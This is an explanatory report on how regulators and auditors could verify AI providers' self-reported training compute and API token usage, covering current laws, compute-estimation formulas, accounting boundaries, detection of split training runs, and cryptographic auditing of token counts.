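# Verifiable reporting of AI training compute and API usage across providers

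## What is reported, to whom, and how a report can fall short

Companies that build large AI models report two quantities to governments and the public: training compute and API usage. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to make a model. Laws state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and only the largest training runs today reach 10^26 FLOP. API usage is the amount of work a model does for customers whose software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). Companies usually count and bill this work in tokens, the pieces of text, each about the size of a short word, that a language model reads and writes. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, and verifiable reporting is the set of methods others could use to check them.

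A provider is a company that trains AI models or serves them to others, and reports figures about doing so. It may own its chips or rent them from a cloud host. Its customers send API requests and pay for the tokens. The collector, which receives the report, is a regulator, an auditor or, in some proposals, a treaty organisation. Hosts and customers matter because they hold records that the provider does not control, such as the host's record of how many chips it rented out and for how long, and the customer's invoices.

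One proposal in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is for developers to notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and for the host to verify that notification before giving them access to a large cluster. This does little about a provider that owns its data centres, and the Board acknowledges that developers can avoid some hardware checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Export controls face a similar problem. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

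### Why a provider may want a low figure

The most obvious motive for underreporting is to stay below a legal threshold. California's frontier AI law, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a run took 1.2 × 10^26, the provider would need to omit only a sixth of the total to escape the law, and a dispute over which preparatory runs count might account for that much. For a run of 10^27, it would have to omit nine tenths. The temptation to underreport is therefore greatest just above the threshold, where the distortion needed is smallest and hardest to spot. Under a cap on compute, which some treaty proposals contain, the temptation exists at any total, because each unreported operation lets the provider perform one more.

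Providers also have strategic reasons not to disclose these figures. A compute total gives rivals a hint of how large the next model will be, and token totals track revenue. The stakes are higher between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as the location or size of computing capacity, could reveal other sensitive information.

Public disclosure has been shrinking. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they publish, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI lists compute among the major gaps. Outsiders can still estimate training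 compute, so they would probably challenge a wildly false figure. But an estimate with a wide margin of error does little to show whether a run near a threshold crossed it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Four laws attach duties to a compute threshold. Two of them have yet to take effect.

| Law | Compute threshold | Does the provider hand over a compute figure? | Who receives reports, who enforces | Status |
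|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in technical documentation, on request | AI Office of the European Commission | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No, threshold only | Office of Emergency Services receives; Attorney General enforces | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | No, threshold only | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives; Attorney General enforces | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
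| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | No, threshold only | State emergency management agency receives; Attorney General enforces | Takes effect 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 2028 |

Only the EU AI Act requires providers to hand over the compute figure itself. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. An annex to the Act also includes training compute in the technical documentation that providers must keep and give to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office can demand more information and evaluate the model, but it starts from the provider's own figure.

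California's law uses compute to decide which companies it covers, but none of the six duties listed in the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) requires them to report compute or usage. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. All covered developers must publish transparency reports, report safety incidents, set up internal channels for whistleblowers and tell employees about their rights. Each provider in effect decides for itself whether it meets the threshold, and if a company puts its largest run at 9 × 10^25 operations, the state has no filed number to dispute.

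According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers responded to opposition by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. These changes made the bill depend more on the compute figure while removing the auditor who might have checked it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the finished law as one that trusts companies to disclose their practices and empowers government bodies to verify what they claim, but for compute there is no claim to verify. An employee might still speak up, but the law's whistleblower protection covers staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the engineer who knows how long the cluster ran.

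New York and Illinois follow California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states, with Illinois closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of the other two. Illinois adds a yearly compliance check by an independent auditor for frontier developers whose revenue topped $500 million the year before, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This is a real advance, but it won't catch a company that under-reports its compute to stay below the 10^26 threshold, because a company hires the auditor only if it accepts that the law covers it.

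None of the four laws requires providers to report their total API usage. The EU Act comes closest, because the Commission may consider how many registered business users a model has when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk. However, a count of users does not show how much they use the model, and providers do not have to report that count regularly.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, described in FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules covering, among other things, the computing power used in training, but it is not law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

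Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has pushed hardest on this last point. In October 2026 it proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI had already outlined such a duty in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require covered developers to file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of any material change in how far they have automated their research. The reports would be based on auditable measures, such as the share of compute used for autonomous research, with companies' own estimates only as a supplement. Developers would also have to keep internal records, which the regulator could examine itself or through an accredited verifier.

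The August blueprint does more to address under-reporting than the state laws do. It would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, and protect a company that corrects its own errors in good faith. But it does not call for a total of training compute or of API usage. It also covers only developers that have both trained or begun training a model at 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so a developer that understates either figure to below its threshold would not be covered.

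### How a figure comes out too low

Under-reporting means stating a figure lower than the true one, which a provider can do in several ways. The simplest is omission, where a training run on a rented cluster never enters the log or a stream of API requests bypasses the meter. In misclassification, the event is logged under a label that keeps it out of the total. A provider might file part of a main training run under "experiments", or paying customers' requests under "internal testing". In alteration, somebody changes a logged figure before the report goes out, for example from 8,000,000 tokens to 800,000. Finally, a provider can show different logs to different parties, which cryptographers call equivocation or a split view. Each customer sees a log that contains that customer's requests, while the collector sees a shorter one, so every party's own check succeeds.

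These routes call for different defences, depending mainly on whether they threaten integrity or completeness. Integrity means that nobody can change or remove a recorded event without detection. Completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded.

A usage log can be incomplete from the start, or it can lose its integrity when someone alters it later. Suppose a provider serves five API requests, of 400, 900, 300, 1,200 and 700 tokens, for a true total of 3,500. If its software skips the fourth request and then seals the log with flawless cryptography, the log will be tamper-proof but will always show 2,300 tokens. If the software instead records all five requests in an ordinary spreadsheet and an employee later changes 900 to 90, the total drops to 2,690. Cryptography is very good at preventing such alterations, but preventing omissions requires evidence from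 outside the log, such as a customer who remembers sending the fourth request.

### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash, or work back from a hash to an unknown file. A collector that kept the hash of last month's file can therefore tell whether the file it sees today is the same one.

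A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A provider that has signed "this request used 900 tokens" cannot later plausibly deny having made that statement, but the signature doesn't show that the count is correct.

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. The provider hashes the data together with a long random number and publishes the result. Later it can reveal both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the data hasn't changed. Without the random number, a rival could discover a provider's monthly token count by hashing every plausible count until one matched.

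A Merkle tree extends this to long lists. The provider hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are h1 to h4, it computes h12 from h1 and h2, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. To prove that the third entry is in the list, the provider shows that entry together with h4 and h12, and the checker recomputes the path to the root. The proof grows very slowly with the length of the list, and takes 20 hashes for about a million entries. If all parties compare roots and find the same one, they know that the provider has shown them the same list and not different sets of books. Comparing roots does not reveal events that the provider never entered in the list.

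A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, it could commit to the compute of each of its training runs and then prove that they add up to less than 10^26 FLOP, without disclosing any individual run. The proof covers only the runs in the commitment, so it would still verify if the provider left one out.

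### The sampling rule

Collectors cannot inspect every record, so they sample. Suppose that a share f of the items on a list is false and an auditor draws k of them at random. Each draw misses the false items with probability 1 − f, and all k draws miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the items are false (f = 5%) and the auditor draws 30 of them (k = 30), the chance of finding at least one false item is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. To reach 95%, the auditor needs 59 draws. Thirty draws work about as well on ten million records as on ten thousand, so sampling from a longer list takes little extra work. But if only 1% of the items are false, 30 draws have about a 26% chance of including one, and the auditor needs 299 draws to reach 95%.

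The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false item drawn. If a check catches only half of them, f is effectively halved, and the 79% falls to about 53%. The provider must also commit to its list, for example by publishing a Merkle root, before it learns which items the auditor will draw. Otherwise it could correct those items first. Sampling works less well for training compute, where one false entry can matter more than all the rest. A single understated run among 10,000 records has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 30 draws. Auditors can draw large entries more often, but an understated run looks small on the list, and a run left off the list cannot be drawn at all.

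## Calculating and delimiting training compute

A collector can try to recalculate a reported training compute figure from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) allow both methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, points out that both give only approximations. The provider also supplies most of the inputs, so the collector needs to know which of them could make the total too low.

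### The two calculations

A language model consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In training, the model first processes some text and predicts each next token, which is the forward pass. The software then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which is the backward pass. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the training compute C in FLOP is therefore

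C ≈ 6 × N × D.

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. This formula suits large dense transformers, the standard design in which every parameter helps process every token. It leaves out most of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but the omission rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gave a result about 6% below that of a detailed calculation.

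The hardware-based calculation is

C = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation.

The peak rate is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. The Commission uses 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Real jobs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for other steps to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. According to Erben and colleagues, it is typically between 20% and 60% for language models.

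When a cluster contains more than one type of chip, the provider has to convert the chip-hours. The Commission's examples put the older A100 at 300 trillion operations per second, so at peak an H100-hour equals about 3.3 A100-hours. A provider that logged its H100-hours as A100-hours would understate their compute by about 70%, even if the number of hours was correct. For mixed clusters, the Commission averages the peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. With 1,000 H100s and 3,000 A100s, the average is about 472 trillion operations per second per chip. If the A100s stop halfway through, the provider has to calculate compute for the two periods separately and add the results.

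### What complicates the formulas

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, called experts, so N must be the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all of them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls between the two. Anyone can check the active count of a published model, but for a closed model the collector has to rely on the provider or inspect the design.

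To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. The Commission excludes this extra work, as does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. They reason that recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable. A hardware-based estimate whose utilisation figure counts everything the chips did could therefore be a third higher than the reportable total.

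A provider can more easily understate its total by mixing number formats. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission and the Forum count operations in all formats equally, but the peak rate and the utilisation must refer to the same format. A job running at 35% of the 16-bit peak is running at 17.5% of the 8-bit peak. If a provider multiplies the 16-bit peak by 17.5%, it halves its reported total while its reported chip-hours stay the same.

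When one chip runs jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the shortest format, even though this may overstate the total. They are less cautious about models with one-bit parameters, for which they suggest the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16. They derive that number from energy savings, but if all operations count equally, using less energy per operation does not reduce the count.

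Reinforcement learning can leave a much larger gap. The model generates many attempts at a task, something grades them, and training favours the better ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, which 6 × N × D leaves out. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten. Generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so the formula counts only 23% of the total. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move took 10^11.

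The hardware formula covers generation if the provider includes the chips that did it. Those chips may be outside the main training cluster, and the same kind of chip also serves customers, so a provider could report the hours spent on generation as hours spent serving customers.

### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B is useful for trying out both formulas because its inputs are public. The model dates from 2024, so it illustrates the arithmetic and not the size of current runs. It has 405 billion parameters, and the usual figures for its training are about 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.8 million H100-hours. The model-based estimate is

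6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Multiplying the GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds and by the H100's peak rate gives about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the most the chips could have done in that time. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this maximum gives a utilisation of about 35%. The job would have taken about 78 days on the 16,384 H100s that Erben and colleagues report.

The 35% utilisation figure comes from dividing one result by the other, so it doesn't confirm either. The hardware formula gives an independent estimate only if somebody measures utilisation separately. Assuming a typical value is a poor substitute. The Commission's examples assume 50%, which for Llama would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45% more than the model-based estimate.

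### When the two estimates disagree

Some disagreement between the two estimates is normal. Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough public information. A collector can learn different things from a gap depending on its direction.

Suppose the provider of a model like Llama reported the correct number of tokens but only 12 million H100-hours. The chips would have had to run at 89% of their peak, far above the usual range, so the collector would have good reason to look for missing hours. If the provider instead reported the correct hours but only 10 trillion tokens, the model-based estimate would drop to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilisation to 22%, which is low but believable. The provider could blame hardware failures or a slow network. If it cut the tokens and the chip-hours by the same proportion, the two estimates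 would agree as well as before.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. That test might expose a clumsy report, but it would miss the small omission a provider just above a threshold needs to appear below it. They acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraudulent reporting.

They also propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If one estimate is half what it should be, the result falls by 29%, so a provider would benefit from understating whichever estimate is harder to check. Using the higher estimate would weaken that incentive, though it would overstate compute for some honest providers.

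For regulation, Erben and colleagues mainly favour the hardware-based method. Cloud hosts and public information can help establish how many chips a provider used, and the provider need not reveal its model design or dataset size. This seems right to me as far as under-reporting goes, because chip-hours are recorded outside the company more often than training tokens are.

### What belongs in the count

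Even with a correct formula, it is still unclear which work counts as training. Companies follow shared accounting rules for money, but compute has no generally accepted equivalent, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an undated commentary.

This mattered less when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, which AI models generate, and on distillation, in which a "teacher" model helps train another. Post-training, the training that follows pre-training, has grown too. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that it used about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model.

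The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. But it lists many exceptions, and the list matches the industry brief on several points.

| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Included | No specific rule, but only the best variant needs reporting | Included |
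| Failed or discarded experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | No specific rule | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a fixed teacher model | Excluded | No specific rule | Excluded |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Combining separately trained models | Included | Included if the developer then trains them together | Depends on the method; sometimes only the largest model counts |

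The argument for excluding failed runs is that people learn from them but the final model inherits none of their parameters. Erben and colleagues compare this learning to learning from earlier research, which no developer counts either. Excluding failed runs is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a model can do. But it would also let a provider avoid reporting work by calling it a failed run, and a collector comparing the reported total with the provider's chips will find chip-hours that belong to no declared model. Providers could report the excluded work on a separate line, which would keep the model's total comparable with others and still give the collector a figure to check.

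DeepSeek-V3's technical report put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s that Erben and colleagues mention. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but readers can still easily mistake it for the cost of developing the model. If the earlier experiments had used ten times as many chip-hours, the published figure would have been the same, and all three sets of rules would have allowed the omission.

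The rules differ more on synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude that compute, because other models could reuse the data and an auditor would struggle to tell which model generated it. They concede that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recitals include synthetic data generation in training compute. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so a provider might be able to remove the generation compute from its total by publishing the data.

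Distillation can hide more compute. Suppose a provider spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP training a teacher model for internal use, then 5 × 10^24 FLOP training a smaller model with the teacher's help. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total excludes the teacher's training but includes the compute used to generate private data with the teacher. The argument for this rule is that nobody knows how to divide the teacher's compute among the models it helps to train, and counting all of it for each one would greatly inflate the totals of several modest models. At minimum, a collector should ask whether a teacher existed and how large it was.

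Similar problems arise when a provider buys training data by sending queries to another company's model. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data appears to cover this, but the buyer usually doesn't know how many active parameters the model has and can't inspect the chips it runs on. Generating a trillion tokens with 400 billion active parameters would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 8% of the EU threshold, which could push a model just below the threshold over it. A collector could get the number of tokens from the seller's usage records.

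Rules on combining models can change a total by much more. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest by default, giving a total of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would count the training behind all the combined parameters, giving 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recognise that providers could use their rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if providers start to do so. The Commission's rule is safer here, since a regulator may not learn that a provider has hidden compute until after the models are in use.

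Even with the boundary settled, the Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to about 1.24 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. A provider that deliberately chose the low end would not be using its best judgement, and it must document its assumptions, but a collector would find bad faith hard to prove.

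Erben and colleagues would let providers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that errors of this size matter little because thresholds work in multiples of ten. This is true of most models but not of one just above a threshold. For example, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported at just over 9.6 × 10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25. The Forum is stricter and allows only approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

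### Splitting one run into several jobs

A provider can also try to stay below a threshold by dividing one training run into smaller jobs. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. In the simplest version, the provider runs the jobs one after another, each starting from the partly trained model that the last one produced. The provider can also run several jobs in parallel on different cloud accounts and regularly combine their results. It might also disguise training as another kind of work, such as a weather simulation or customer service.

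Seferis and Fist propose a detection method that relies on cloud hosts. They assume fewer than ten hosts can support frontier training. These hosts would record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, verify their customers' identities, and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Hosts already collect much of this information but share little of it. Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty to be getting the US, the EU and China to agree on a common procedure.

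They also assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months. They would consider it a success if avoiding detection stretched a run to three years or more, because the rest of the field would have advanced by then.

Their method first sorts jobs by whether they reach limits on total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, so that the method also detects pieces of a larger run.

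The next step is to add up one customer's suspicious jobs that ran in sequence, as well as parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. The customer faces inspection if the sum reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three to four years. For example, twenty consecutive jobs of 6 × 10^24 operations add up to 1.2 × 10^26. Completing a run of 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 3,000 H100s at 35% utilisation.

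Seferis and Fist argue for the method case by case and report no experiments. Their argument about disguised jobs is fairly convincing, because adding fake traffic to a training job doesn't reduce the operations or bandwidth that the training needs. Their treatment of sequential jobs also looks sound, although it would produce many false alarms. The method adds up sequential jobs even when they are unrelated, so a company that trains many separate models could routinely reach the limit. Seferis and Fist think the cost of extra inspections would be acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training, but they don't estimate how many inspections there would be.

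Splitting a training run into parallel jobs across providers is hard to hide because the jobs have to keep exchanging data. The parallel copies of a model ordinarily exchange roughly a model's worth of data after every batch, which is about 810 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight H100s each. They argue that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave large, regular transfers that a host could spot, since training jobs normally exchange no data with the outside world.

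They acknowledge that the method fails if parallel jobs need almost no communication. A developer might train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and join them at the end. Nobody had shown this to work at frontier scale in the research they cite, but a rule that counts only the largest component would omit the compute used to train the other experts.

The method also searches one customer at a time, so it depends on identity checks that link accounts held by subsidiaries or front companies. It needs a host independent of the provider, which a company training in its own data centres does not have.

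## Recording API usage so that totals cannot be lowered unnoticed

API usage is the sum of a huge number of small requests, and for most of them, a customer knows the request took place. Customers can therefore give a collector evidence that is unavailable for training compute, which comes from a few very large jobs they never see. However, customers can confirm a provider's total only if everyone counts the same thing.

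### What counts as usage

A provider could state its usage in several units, and each of them offers a way to arrive at a low total.

| Event | What one unit is | How the total can come out low |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One call to a model and its reply | The provider logs a file of 10,000 calls as a single request |
| Input token | A piece of the text sent to the model, including earlier conversation | The provider leaves out text that the model reads from a cache |
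| Output token | A piece of the text that the customer receives | The provider counts with longer tokens |
| Hidden reasoning token | A piece of the working that the model writes before its answer | The provider leaves it out, and the customer can't see it to count it |
| Agent session | All the calls that follow from one instruction | The provider counts sessions where others count calls |

Most of the raw data already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all give customers token counts for individual requests. Anthropic's usage record has separate fields for input tokens, output tokens, tokens written to a cache, tokens read from it and reasoning tokens.

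Separate fields are useful because a single total doesn't show which kinds of tokens were counted. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of a call that used 2,624 reasoning tokens to produce an answer of a few hundred tokens. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and Google charges for reasoning and answer together. A provider that reported only the text customers received would leave out most of the tokens in that call.

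Caching can make an even bigger difference. A cache stores the work a model has already done on a piece of text, so the model doesn't have to repeat it when the same text is sent again. Agents resend text constantly because they work through a task in many steps. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, where the first sends 2,000 tokens and each later one resends the whole conversation plus 500 new tokens. The ten calls contain 42,500 input tokens, of which only 6,500 are new. A provider could defend reporting either figure, and a provider that counted sessions would report one session.

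Providers also use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokeniser cuts a page into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,250, the second provider's total will be 25% higher for the same work. Batch jobs, in which customers submit many requests together and accept a delay for a lower price, mainly cause errors when collectors estimate token counts from revenue. At half the usual price, $1 million of batch sales represents twice as many tokens as $1 million of ordinary sales.

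Even investors don't get these figures. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the company's stock market filing contains no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. They want US regulators to require such figures, with a common definition of a token, just as oil and gas producers must report output and average prices under common definitions. Agreeing on one token for every model would be difficult, so providers could keep their own tokens for billing and also report the number of characters, which anyone with the text can recount.

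The amount of text alone does not measure computation, since a million tokens from a small model may take a hundredth of the computation of a million from a large one. A usage record therefore has to name the model. Checking that the named model produced the answer requires other methods, such as re-execution.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Many customers buy access to a model through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from the company that developed it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

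It isn't obvious who should report usage sold through a cloud marketplace. Say a developer serves 600 billion tokens to its direct customers, and marketplace customers use another 400 billion from the same model, for a true total of 1,000 billion. If the developer and the cloud provider both report the marketplace tokens, the collector's total is 1,400 billion. If each leaves them to the other, the total is 600 billion. In either case, both companies could honestly believe they had followed the rules.

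Accountants already face a version of this problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic would record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances estimated that recording only its share would lower its revenue by 6–10%. The choice affects token totals more, because a marketplace request is either counted in full or left out. If tokens are roughly proportional to revenue, leaving these requests out would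 remove nearly half of Anthropic's usage.

The simplest remedy is for both companies to report each marketplace request under the same identifier. The collector can then count each request once and look for identifiers that only one company reported. Each company's reports would be a check on the other's, although the cloud companies are not fully independent. Amazon, for example, holds an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times.

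### Opposite reasons to misstate a token count

A provider that bills by the token gains by overstating token counts to its customers, but also by understating them to a collector that sets limits or duties according to usage. Researchers in 2025 mostly studied overcharging, and only some of what they built also works against under-reporting.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a tokeniser's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), and the provider could bill for four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). The customer receives the same word either way and can't tell which tokens the model generated.

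One defence requires the provider to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many providers use top-p sampling, in which the model picks only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a billed token falls outside that set, the model could not have produced it. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest version of a text that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

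A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest version. The researchers wrote a program that repeatedly splits the token with the highest number in the vocabulary, since these tokens tend to be long. After a set number of splits, the program checks once whether the result could have come from the model, and if not, it reports the true tokens. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. With a small Llama model, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99, but by only 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. These results used a fairly high randomness setting, and the program succeeds at settings above those that make a model follow its own probabilities exactly. So the threat to ordinary bills may be modest as long as providers disclose the probabilities, but without disclosure, a provider could split every word into single letters.

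They propose charging by the character. They show that when prices are added up token by token, providers have no incentive to split tokens only if each token's price depends on its characters alone. A provider could keep its average profit by setting the price per character to its old price per token times the average number of tokens per character, although it would earn more on some texts than on others.

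This trick can probably lower a total much less than it can raise one, because tokenisers are designed to pack text into few tokens. A provider that wants a low total would do better to leave requests out. Character counts still help the collector, who can compare them across providers and check them against any text a customer has kept. They don't help with reasoning that the customer never sees.

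In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so a provider could add a lot to the bill by inventing some. In their system, the provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses a program chosen by an auditor to turn each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The provider hashes these embeddings into a Merkle tree and gives the root to the auditor. The customer then picks blocks and tokens at random, and the provider has to show that their embeddings belong to the tree.

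This catches a provider that bills for tokens it never put in the tree, but the provider could still pad the tree with low-effort text. So the auditor also runs two small neural networks. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how relevant the block is to the answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and continues if the scores are poor. If no check succeeds, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer may ask to see the reasoning itself.

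Sun and colleagues tested the system on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model about medicine, code, mathematics and general questions. On average it detected up to 94.7% of inflated records when there were three invented tokens for every real one. When the provider forged only 10% of tokens, it detected 40.1%. The two networks also wrongly flagged about 12% of blocks and 17% of token samples from honest reasoning. One reason may be that real reasoning contains false starts and digressions that have little to do with the final answer.

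CoIn would do almost nothing against under-reporting. If a model produced 10,000 reasoning tokens and the provider built the tree from 2,000 of them, every embedding in the tree would be genuine. The provider could keep the parts most relevant to the answer, so the neural networks would be less likely to flag the tree. The commitment would still help, because it fixes the count at the time of the answer and the provider can't revise it when a report is due. The approach in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* may also be useful, since an estimate of how long the reasoning should have been could expose counts that are too low as well as too high. The estimate would have to be quite accurate to catch small omissions.

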